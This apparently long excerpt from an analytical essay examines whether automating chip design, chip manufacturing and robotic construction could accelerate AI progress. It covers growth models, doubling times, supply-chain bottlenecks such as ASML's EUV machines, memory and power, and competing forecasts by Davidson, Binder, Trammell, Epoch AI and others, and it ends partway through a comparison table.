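Davidson and colleagues expect hardware research to be harder to automate than software research, partly because the experiments are physical. Engineers can test a circuit in simulation, so an AI system can try thousands of designs and learn from the results. But to test a new transistor structure or material, they need to make it. An advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to pass through a factory, so a team that waits for each full result before planning the next experiment can run only about three a year.

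Researchers don't always need to run the full manufacturing process. They can test a few steps in isolation, simulate others and run many variations in parallel. Better AI could make each of these more informative, and could learn more from the measurements that factories already collect. As with small experiments in AI research, people disagree about how often these tests and simulations predict what will happen in the real process. Wafers used for experiments also take up factory capacity that could have made chips for sale.

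Data are also harder to get. Davidson and colleagues note that much of the relevant knowledge passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices, outside AI companies. 虎嗅网 adds that chip companies keep most real designs private, and that start-ups selling their own chips struggle to get access because they are seen as competitors. One way around this is to work with a chip company, as OpenAI has with AMD, which has both the designs and a reason to share them. In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it, too, was looking to build a chip design team.

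### How far chips can improve

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about six in total before reaching Landauer's limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use far more, partly because they need strong signals to avoid errors and partly because moving data takes energy.

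At 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold improvement would take about 11 years and a millionfold improvement about 34. If research went ten times as fast, and manufacturing could keep up, those periods would shrink to about 14 months and three and a half years. These comparisons are rough because the historical rate is for compute per dollar, while Landauer's limit is about energy. A chip could come close to the energy limit and still be expensive to make.

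The hundredfold figure is more relevant to the first years of a chip design loop, because going much further would probably require a different technology and new equipment to manufacture it. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get below Landauer's limit.

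## Could robots automate the building of chips and data centres?

A better chip design adds computing power only after a factory makes the chip and a data centre installs it. In the chip production loop, AI and robots take over that physical work, and the chips they make run more AI and control more robots. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to automate this loop last, because it covers the widest range of tasks and robotics has advanced slowly. They also think it is the loop most likely to sustain an acceleration on its own. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict, they put the chance at about 80%, compared with 65% for chip design and 50% for software.

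### From raw materials to a running data centre

The table follows the supply chain, with the times that companies faced in 2025 and 2026.

| Link | Time to make or build | Suppliers | Work that people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic materials | About 3 days for steel, a week for aluminium or cement | Many | Mining, maintenance |
| Lithography machines for leading chips | 12 to 18 months from order to delivery | One: ASML | Assembly, testing, installation |
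| Chip factories | 2 to 4 years for a new one, about 2 for a major upgrade | Three at the leading edge: TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Construction, installing tools, repairs |
| Memory for AI chips | Years for a new factory | Three: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | As in other chip factories |
| Advanced packaging | About 18 months to 2 years for a new plant | Mainly TSMC | Construction, installing tools, repairs |
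| Very large data centres | 2 to 5 years | Many | Most building and electrical work |
| Electricity supply | 3 to 5 years for a large transformer, 3 to 7 for a grid connection | Several makers, but usually one local grid | Most manufacturing and line work |

The times for lithography machines and new chip factories come from *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States. The times for factory upgrades and data centres come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The times for electrical equipment come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. The production times for materials come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

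ASML is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the only ones that can print the smallest features on leading AI chips. Each costs about $300 million, and ASML makes roughly 65 to 70 a year. Assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup in the customer's factory.

According to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026), ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over two and a half years. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that ASML's planned supply still won't fully meet demand in either year. Customers are already eager to secure machines for 2030, according to Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

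Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the founder of the chip research company SemiAnalysis, identifies processors, memory and power as the three big bottlenecks to expanding AI compute. According to notes on the interview, *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, it takes about 3.5 EUV machines to supply a gigawatt of AI chips, so the roughly 700 machines that should exist by 2030 could supply at most 200 gigawatts. The notes also describe how the bottleneck moved from packaging in 2023 to power and data centres, then to processors and memory from 2026, and predict that it will reach EUV machines in 2028. Extra labour at one stage of the supply chain therefore helps only until another stage becomes the bottleneck.

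Memory is the most visible shortage of 2026. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. By June, SK hynix and Micron had sold all they could make that year. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks* puts memory at about 30% of big technology companies' capital spending.

An AI company can get more memory faster by outbidding other buyers than by waiting for new factories, but this doesn't increase the world's supply.

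Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one component, shows that part of the chip supply chain can expand quickly when demand is strong. TSMC's capacity for its main AI packaging method was above 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, with a target of about 90,000 for the end of 2026. A new packaging plant now takes two years or less to build, down from three to five.

Data centres don't depend on a single supplier, but very large ones still take years to build. Epoch AI cites a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, planned for completion two years after construction began, and Meta's Hyperion, which has a lead time of four to five years. Getting power can take longer than constructing the building. Besides the waits for transformers and grid connections, manufacturers have booked orders into 2028 for switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits. Tom's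 Hardware cites an estimate that 30–50% of the large data centres due to open in 2026 would open late or not at all.

### How robots could close the loop

The argument that robots could speed up this chain has four steps:

1. AI designs the chips, tools and factories, plans the work and controls the machines.
2. Robots do the physical work that people do now, from laying pipes to repairing lithography machines.
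3. Robots also build more robots, and the factories that make their parts.
4. Output then grows as fast as the whole stock of machines can copy itself, because it no longer depends on the number of human workers.

Today, a company that builds another factory has to find people to staff it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this is why we consume about four fifths of what we produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If factories could produce their own workers, it would make sense to put far more of their output into building new factories.

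*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a network of factories that copies itself as a whole, so no individual robot has to. Some of the factories make parts for machines that make other machines. Humanoid robots would be useful at first because most equipment is designed for human bodies. Later, purpose-built machines would probably be more efficient.

Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this advice could double each worker's output, and that better management could triple the output of whole firms. Output could double again if office workers replaced by AI moved into manual jobs. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. That seems high for the chip industry, where machines already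 do most of the production and many delays aren't caused by slow workers.

### What robots can do in 2026

Robots are still far from running the production chain for chips and data centres. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type factories made in 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
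| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Car and electronics factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Various, including military |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |

The rapid growth in humanoid robots is a poor guide to the future, because it started from almost nothing and most humanoids can't yet do much useful work. Production of robotic arms, which already do a lot of useful work, has grown slowly.

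Binder argues that robots mainly lack control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. Newer systems learn from recordings of people operating robots remotely. They can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but these tasks are much easier than repairing a $300 million machine.

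In chip factories, automated equipment already moves and processes the wafers, and people mainly maintain and repair it. The Samsung engineer thinks even perfectly reliable humanoids might raise a factory's output by less than 1%. Robots could add more in construction, because workers still do most of it by hand and every site is different. Robots on building sites still mostly do narrow jobs such as surveying and marking out floor plans. If robots speed up the chip supply chain, it will probably be mainly by building factories, power plants and tools rather than by making chips in existing factories.

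Robots would take time to produce. Denain and Rivière find that the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. These figures assume that people still run the factories.

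Robots also need chips. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. On that basis, the world's stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million human-level AI workers. Ten million robots that each needed as much computing power as a human brain would use the entire stock, leaving nothing for AI research. Robots doing simple tasks may need far less, and the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. But in the early stages, robots built to expand chip production could compete with AI research for chips.

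### What a doubling time means

A doubling time is how long something takes to become twice as large. If it stays constant at D years, the time to grow N-fold is:

t = D · log₂(N)

If the supply chain from mines to data centres must grow tenfold, it has to double about 3.3 times, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10. That takes about 3.3 years if the chain doubles every year, and about 10 years if it doubles every three years.

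| Doubling time | Tenfold growth | Hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5.3 years | 18 years | 35 years |

The last row corresponds to growth of 14% a year, the rate that the industry association SEMI projects for leading-edge chip factories. AI compute has grown much faster. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, because the chips improved and AI took a growing share of factory output. As that share approaches its limit, compute will depend more on how fast the industry can build factories. An automated supply chain that doubled every year might therefore only keep compute growing at roughly its recent pace. To accelerate that growth, the chain would have to double faster, or chips would have to keep improving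 quickly too.

### How fast could an automated industrial base double?

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that an automated industrial base could initially double in about a year. They assume today's machines and abundant AI to control them.

One method is to estimate how long factories would take to produce output worth as much as their own buildings and equipment. US manufacturing produces value each year equal to about 48% of the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Human labour accounts for roughly half of the cost, but Davidson and Hadshar think automated factories could more than make up for this by running day and night. They expect better management by AI to cut the doubling time further, to a year or less.

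The other method starts with a single humanoid robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would produce $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer already has a factory, and building new factories quickly is expensive. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar have less confidence in this method.

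Binder's estimate covers the whole economy. US government tables record how much equipment each of about 400 industries uses and what it buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore needed to make aluminium. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* replaces the human workers in these tables with robots and computers. It then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced.

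As a simplified example, suppose that equipment worth $100 can produce another $56 worth a year after allowing for materials and wear. If the new equipment goes to work at once, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.56 a year and doubles in:

ln 2/0.56 = 1.24 years

| Scenario | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run for their current hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Factories run almost continuously | 0.79 | 11 months |
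| The same, with realistic construction delays | 0.63 | 13 months |
| Production methods redesigned for robots | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

Part 3 explains the last row. Factories without people need no offices or driver's cabs, and in a fast-growing economy, cheap equipment that wears out sooner would be preferable. Some older methods would also become attractive if robots made labour cheap. For example, a steel mill from 1947 used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel.

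These rates apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that energy production, a good proxy for the size of the economy, would take about four to five years to double after full automation, and roughly half as long to double again.

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on similar US data and Binder was among those who suggested Davidson and Hadshar's first method. The estimates also assume that AI can do all the necessary work. Still, production of some goods has grown this fast even with human workers. Denain and Rivière report that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Manufacturers achieved this partly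 by converting existing car factories.

None of the estimates is specifically about chips. In the discussion under Part 1, one reader argued that the semiconductor industry might hold everything else back because it is very complex and slow to expand. The author replied that chip production makes up only a small part of the physical capital that an automated economy needs, so society could build extra chip capacity early to make up for the delays. That is a good reason to think chips wouldn't stop growth in steel or machinery, but we can infer less from it about how fast the supply of chips could grow.

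Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time to shrink as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled one to five times. If the cost of robots halved after every three doublings, the first doubling might take a year, the fourth six months and the seventh three months. Tenfold growth would then take about 2.6 years, compared with 3.3 years if every doubling took a year. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, by analogy with how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply. That is far more speculative, because animals can reproduce without building complex equipment such as lithography machines.

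### Why automating production is enough for growth

Trammell and Korinek compare what happens to an economy when machines take over production with what happens when they take over research. In the simplest case, machines can replace workers completely in production:

Y = A · K + B · L

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers and B is their productivity. A can be read as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.7, no machines wear out and all the machines' output goes into new machines. Then 100 machines become 170 after one year and 289 after two. This growth continues without new ideas, and it speeds up if research also raises A.

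This result is robust because it depends only on machines replacing workers easily enough and people reinvesting a reasonable share of output. Growth can be rapid even if people still do some jobs, such as cutting hair and looking after children, as long as machines can build other machines.

Automating research alone works differently, because ideas get harder to find. If production still needs human workers, better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more automated researchers. Trammell and Korinek use the equation:

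growth rate of technology ∝ A^(λ−β) · L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, and λ and β have the same meanings as in the growth equation for software. Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. For the economy as a whole, the usual estimate of r is only about one third. When technology doubles, the economy can fund twice as much research, but maintaining the same rate of progress takes eight times as much. Automated research would therefore bring a temporary burst of growth, followed by a slowdown.

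But this does not rule out a software-only singularity. Trammell and Korinek note that r is much higher for semiconductors and software than for the whole economy, so automated research in those fields could still lead to explosive growth. They mention one obstacle, which is that some research may depend on information that only real economic activity produces. Automated production would supply more of that information.

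### Delays that labour cannot shorten

The Samsung engineer doubts that AI and robots would make the chip industry grow much faster. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some faults appear only after new equipment has run for weeks or months. Companies introducing the most advanced processes have needed one to two years of test production to raise the share of chips that work. Simulations can't replace these tests, because a change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later.

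The engineer guesses that AI that could do all office work at ten times human speed, together with capable robots, would raise annual growth in leading-edge capacity from 14% to about 17% or 18%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

Binder replies that such delays postpone each factory's output but don't limit how many factories robots can build at once. Many long waits are also mostly time spent in a queue. For example, buyers wait years for a large transformer that takes about three months to make. More transformer factories would shorten that queue.

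A simple equation from Part 3 shows how much the remaining delays matter:

g = a · e^(−g·τ)

Here g is the growth rate, a is the growth rate without delays, and τ (tau) is the average delay between using resources to build something and being able to use the result. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders use the resources gradually. The table starts from Binder's growth rate of 0.79 a year.

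| Average delay | Doubling time | If equipment became twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| 3 years | 27 months | 19 months |

A chip factory that takes three years to build has an average delay of about 18 months, plus the time needed to raise the share of working chips. If the whole chain had similar delays, it would double about every 20 months. This is still much faster than the engineer expects, but long delays make further acceleration difficult. With a three-year delay, making all the equipment twice as productive would cut the doubling time by less than a third.

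The two sides disagree less about the near future than their headline figures suggest. The engineer's estimate covers only the next two to three years, and Binder also finds that energy production could not double within two years of full automation. They disagree mainly about what happens after robots have built the first wave of new factories.

### Undocumented skills and jobs left to people

Physical skills are hard to automate partly because few records of them exist. Davidson and Hadshar note that documents and computer screens provide plenty of data about office work, while data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. Mistakes can also be costly. For example, the Samsung engineer says a robot could confuse two similar seals and fit the wrong one to an expensive machine. Factories would want to test robots for months, at least, before trusting them with such work.

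AI that directs human workers could collect much of the missing data, since the workers would wear cameras and microphones on the job. Companies and workers would have to agree to this. Some skills involve touch, which cameras don't record.

The economists Jones and Tonetti describe a more general problem, in which the tasks that people still do hold back the whole economy even after machines have taken over most of the others. In their model, faster automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would otherwise be. They call these figures very preliminary.

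Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This reply is strong for skills people can learn quickly. Entry-level chip technicians can train in 8 to 10 weeks, but a full qualification takes two years, and the rarest skills in making lithography machines probably take much longer. A shortage of a few hundred specialists could slow production even if millions of other workers were available.

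### Dependence on single suppliers

Only ASML makes EUV machines, so companies can't turn to another supplier if there is a shortage. ASML also depends on specialised suppliers that have their own limits, for example in grinding and polishing optics. Wartime production is only limited evidence that production could expand quickly, because the United States could turn car factories into aircraft factories, but no other industry has factories that could easily switch to making EUV machines. Synthetic rubber may be a better comparison. The United States took four years to build that industry from almost nothing, despite huge government investment.

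AI could help ASML's suppliers design new production lines, and robots could staff them. The Samsung engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML increase production from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Production would have to grow about 75% a year, compared with the planned 30%.

Another option is to make chips with larger features, which don't require EUV machines. A reader of Part 1 suggested that their production would be much easier to expand. These chips do less work per unit of electricity, so a company that relied on them would need more data centres and more power.

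### Energy and raw materials

The need for raw materials would limit growth less than many people expect. Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. As the best deposits ran out, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per ton, which would lower the growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02.

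Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a model where some resource, such as land, can't grow. If that resource earns a share s of all income, long-run growth after automation is:

growth rate of output = (growth rate of technology)/s

They put the share of natural resources below 5%. With a share of 5% and technology improving by 1% a year, output would grow by about 20% a year. Fixed resources would stop growth from accelerating indefinitely, but growth would still be more than ten times as fast as in an economy that depends on human labour.

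Energy is a more serious constraint. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown about fourfold. At today's costs, an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains how one slow sector can limit the growth of the whole economy. If a power plant takes two years to produce enough to replace itself, including everything used to build it, the economy that depends on it can't grow faster than that allows. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses, so the difficulty is building enough equipment to capture, store and transmit it.

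### Permits and politics

The fastest estimates, such as those in Part 3, leave out all the time that regulation takes. But a data centre in the United States may now wait three to seven years just to connect to the grid. Robots can't shorten a legal process, although a developer can sometimes avoid the queue by building its own power plant.

Binder argues that regulation would delay an industrial explosion but probably not prevent it. A country that allowed automated factories would become much richer and stronger than its rivals, so even if some governments banned them, others would be tempted to allow them. Davidson and colleagues expect China and the Gulf states to play a larger part in an explosion that depends on production than in one that depends on software, because they have strong industrial bases and more permissive rules.

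This argument works better for ordinary factories than for the most advanced chips. A company can build a robot factory in almost any country, but it can buy EUV machines only from ASML. The Dutch government could refuse export licences, and a conflict over Taiwan could stop much of the world's production of AI chips. Competition between countries could also slow the loop. If each country insisted on its own supply chain, robots would have to build several versions of the hardest stages instead of expanding the existing ones.

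## How much of the hardware chain would have to be automated?

If robots could build chip factories, the stock of chips could grow, so AI progress could accelerate even if a software-only singularity is impossible. This would not be evidence that software can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

Automating the whole hardware chain, from mines to data centres, would probably be enough, but it would also take the longest. Automating much less of it might be enough if software research and chip research reinforce each other.

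### How two weak loops can make a strong one

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which progress in one kind of research helps the others. In the technological feedback loop, better software gives chip designers more AI labour, and better chips give software researchers more AI labour. In the economic feedback loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

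Suppose that AI does all software research and that r for software is 0.8. Doubling AI labour yields only 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, so progress slows down on fixed hardware. Suppose also that AI does a tenth of chip research. The historical r for chips is about 5, so doubling AI labour yields about half a doubling of chip performance. Neither loop could sustain itself alone, but better software and better chips both multiply the amount of AI labour, which therefore rises by about 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings. This exceeds the initial doubling, so progress accelerates.

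In symbols, let f be the share of a sector's tasks that AI does, with S for software research and H for chip research. The condition for acceleration in this example is:

r_S · f_S + r_H · f_H > 1

The economic loop adds two more terms:

r_S · f_S + r_H · f_H + f_Y + (r_G/w) · f_G > 1

Here f_Y is the share of production tasks that AI does, f_G is its share of research in the rest of the economy, and w is the share of national income that goes to workers, about 0.6. Production has no r because building twice as many machines takes no new ideas. This simplified version of the condition assumes that the economy invests a constant share of its output.

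The table uses an r of 1.2 for software, 5 for chips and one third for other research.

| Where AI does the tasks | Contribution if AI does all of them | 13% in every sector | All software research, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| Chip research | 5.0 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Production | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Other research | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Total | 7.8 | 1.01 | 1.53 |

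*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, also puts the threshold at 13% if AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector. Chip research accounts for most of that total. The paper says that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. The values in the table imply five times as much, but either way chip research is a much better place to start automating.

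Growth also rises sharply as automation nears the threshold. In their model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive. This happens because every gain produces further gains. If a 1% rise in AI labour leads to a further rise of 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, the total is 2%. If each rise is nine tenths of the one before, the total is 10%. If each rise is as large as the one before, the total has no limit.

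### A singularity within six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the simulation produces a singularity within six years.

In the last column of the table, r for software is 1.2, so software research would pass the threshold without the other sectors, which contribute only about 0.33 of the total of 1.53. Automating 5% of the hardware chain changes whether the total passes the threshold only if r for software is between about 0.67 and 1.

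The simplified condition suggests that hardware could make up for a weak software loop. If a shortage of experiments cut software's contribution to 0.5, AI would have to do about 8% of the tasks elsewhere. If software contributed nothing, AI would have to do about 15% of them.

The six-year estimate is less reliable than the threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and note that growth only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. A singularity comes after five years if each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, but after 50 years if each takes 98% as long.

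They also say that physical constraints on building compute will affect the timing. Making and installing a new chip takes longer than three months, and a fixed delay of three months was enough to remove the singularity in the software equation, though not the acceleration.

### Tasks that resist automation

The low thresholds depend mainly on the model's assumption that tasks combine through a Cobb–Douglas function. Under this assumption, AI that can do only 5% of a sector's tasks can raise the sector's output without limit by doing more and more of them. That is hard to believe of a chip factory, where unlimited design work is of little use if nobody can repair the machines.

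If tasks are complements, there is a ceiling. Suppose AI labour is unlimited for a share f of the tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the rest. Output can then rise at most to this multiple of its original level:

ceiling = (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.7, the estimate from American manufacturing, automating 5% of tasks raises output by at most 19%. Automating half raises it about tenfold, and automating 90% about 2,000-fold. Automating a fixed 5% would therefore bring a small one-time gain and no explosion.

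Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They use the term "endogenous dampening" for the way each additional AI worker adds less as their number grows. With σ at 0.7, the ceiling doubles each time the share of tasks left to people falls by about a fifth. For growth to be explosive, each of those falls would have to come sooner than the last.

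This makes the requirement much harder to meet than a threshold of 5% or 13% would be. AI could start by automating a small part of the hardware chain, but it would have to keep automating more, eventually nearly all of it.

The main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is over whether it could do so fast enough. Their model also automates both production and research, but growth accelerates only very slowly over the next 75 years. They base the model on past automation, in which machines' productivity at a given task grew at least three percentage points a year faster than people's.

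The pace of past automation may be a poor guide to office work, where AI has recently improved much faster than earlier machines did, but it is probably a better guide to installing and repairing factory equipment. The hardware chain needs both kinds of work, so Jones and Tonetti's result is a more serious objection to a fast hardware loop than to a fast software loop.

Growth models also usually assume that any number of researchers can work usefully at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a robot factory as a counterexample. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

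Trammell therefore adds the technology for dividing and recombining work, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of research labour and equipment grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

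Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. This test would be much easier to run for software than for chip manufacturing.

### Why the likeliest loops are the slowest to start

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how likely each feedback loop would be to sustain an acceleration after full automation, leaving regulation aside.

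| Loop | Chance on its own | Chance with the loops above it | r | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | About 1.2 | Months to train a model |
| Chip design | 65% | 75% | About 4, before allowing for limits to current technology | Many months to make the chips |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | Above 1 | Years to build factories |

The software estimate is the least secure because r is so close to 1. After allowing for limited experiment compute, Eth and Davidson consider any value of r from 0.5 to 2 reasonable.

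For chip design, Forethought starts from the historical r of 5 and assumes that thinking and design make up 60% of research inputs, which gives 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable AI, which roughly doubles the figure to 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because the easy improvements will already have been made, and lowers it further because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits. A 65% chance seems low for an r this far above 1, and presumably reflects doubt about whether the historical returns will last.

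Chip production is the most likely to have an r above 1, though perhaps only slightly above. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in robot technology pushes r higher. Scarce raw materials could push it lower, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The case for chip production doesn't depend on an estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, but it assumes that robots can do all the work.

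When several loops run together, Forethought adds their values of r, as in the simplified condition above. Even without adding them, if the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one would sustain itself would be about 97%. Forethought's estimate is lower, at 90%, because the loops could fail for the same reason. If greater intelligence doesn't help much with research, all three loops are weaker, and if more compute doesn't lead to more intelligence, both hardware loops are weaker.

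We can't infer much about the next few years from a high chance of eventual acceleration, because r determines whether doublings get shorter, not how long the first one takes. Forethought uses world population as an example of an accelerating loop. It took about 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, so an observer in the year 500 would have had little reason to expect the fast growth of the twentieth century.

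The chip production loop would start far faster than that, but the same problem arises on a smaller scale. The loops that seem most likely to sustain an acceleration need new chips or new factories, so they can't cause an explosion within months. Only the software loop could do that, but its chances of sustaining an acceleration are the most disputed.

### The chips that investors pay for

The supply of AI chips would keep growing even before robots could produce them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. People designed nearly all of the chips behind that growth and built the factories, and investors and customers paid for them.

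That growth has slowed but is still fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A leading company can add computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. At those rates, a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute would own all of it after about eight years. The advantage is therefore temporary, but it could last through the period in which AI research becomes automated.

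With this much growth in compute, a compute bottleneck would stop software progress from accelerating, but progress would continue at something like its present pace. Suppose that compute for experiments is the only limit on software research, so that extra AI labour adds nothing. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, software efficiency would eventually also grow 2.6-fold a year if r is 1, or about 4.2-fold if r is 1.5. Software has recently improved about threefold a year.

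This depends on continued investment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes an economic model in which AI-driven growth supports much larger investments than today's. But investors can change their minds faster than companies can build factories. If spending stopped growing before AI could do much of the hardware work, the assumption of fixed chips would become more realistic.

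### Would broad automation matter more than automated research?

Some economists and forecasters think the focus on research is a mistake. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, expect AI to speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They estimate that private and public R&D together caused only about a fifth of American labour productivity growth since 1988. About half came from giving workers more equipment. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so there is far more money in automating ordinary jobs.

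They also doubt that AI will be able to do all research before it can do most other work. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involved skills such as handling samples, operating equipment and directing studies. AI that could do all of this could also do many less demanding jobs.

If they are right, the hardware chain would not need a separate automation effort. AI would spread through chip factories, construction and mining along with everything else, and the larger economy would pay for more chips. Trammell and Korinek find that automated production raises growth more reliably than automated research, which gives this view some support.

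However, AI researchers work entirely on computers, so a medical scientist is a poor model for them. AI companies know this work better than any other, have records of how their staff do it, and can quickly check many of the results. They also pay researchers very high salaries and need no regulator's permission to replace them. AI research has been among the first kinds of work to change. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, while humanoid robots can't yet do much useful work.

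The historical share of growth also measures what research achieved with a limited number of people, so it doesn't show what would happen if the supply of research labour grew a thousandfold. The most profitable use of AI also need not be the one that matters most for AI progress. Chip research employs few people compared with retail or transport, but in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, each of its tasks contributes far more to an explosion.

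Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger if automated software research runs short of chips, because automating the semiconductor supply chain and the industries that serve it is already a large part of the broad automation they describe.

### Three sequences

Three sequences cover most of the disagreement about how the feedback loops could combine. The table shows what an observer would probably see early in each one.

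| | Software first | All loops together | Software stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Far above its old pace within months | Near its recent pace, then faster each year | A burst, then a return to something like its recent pace |
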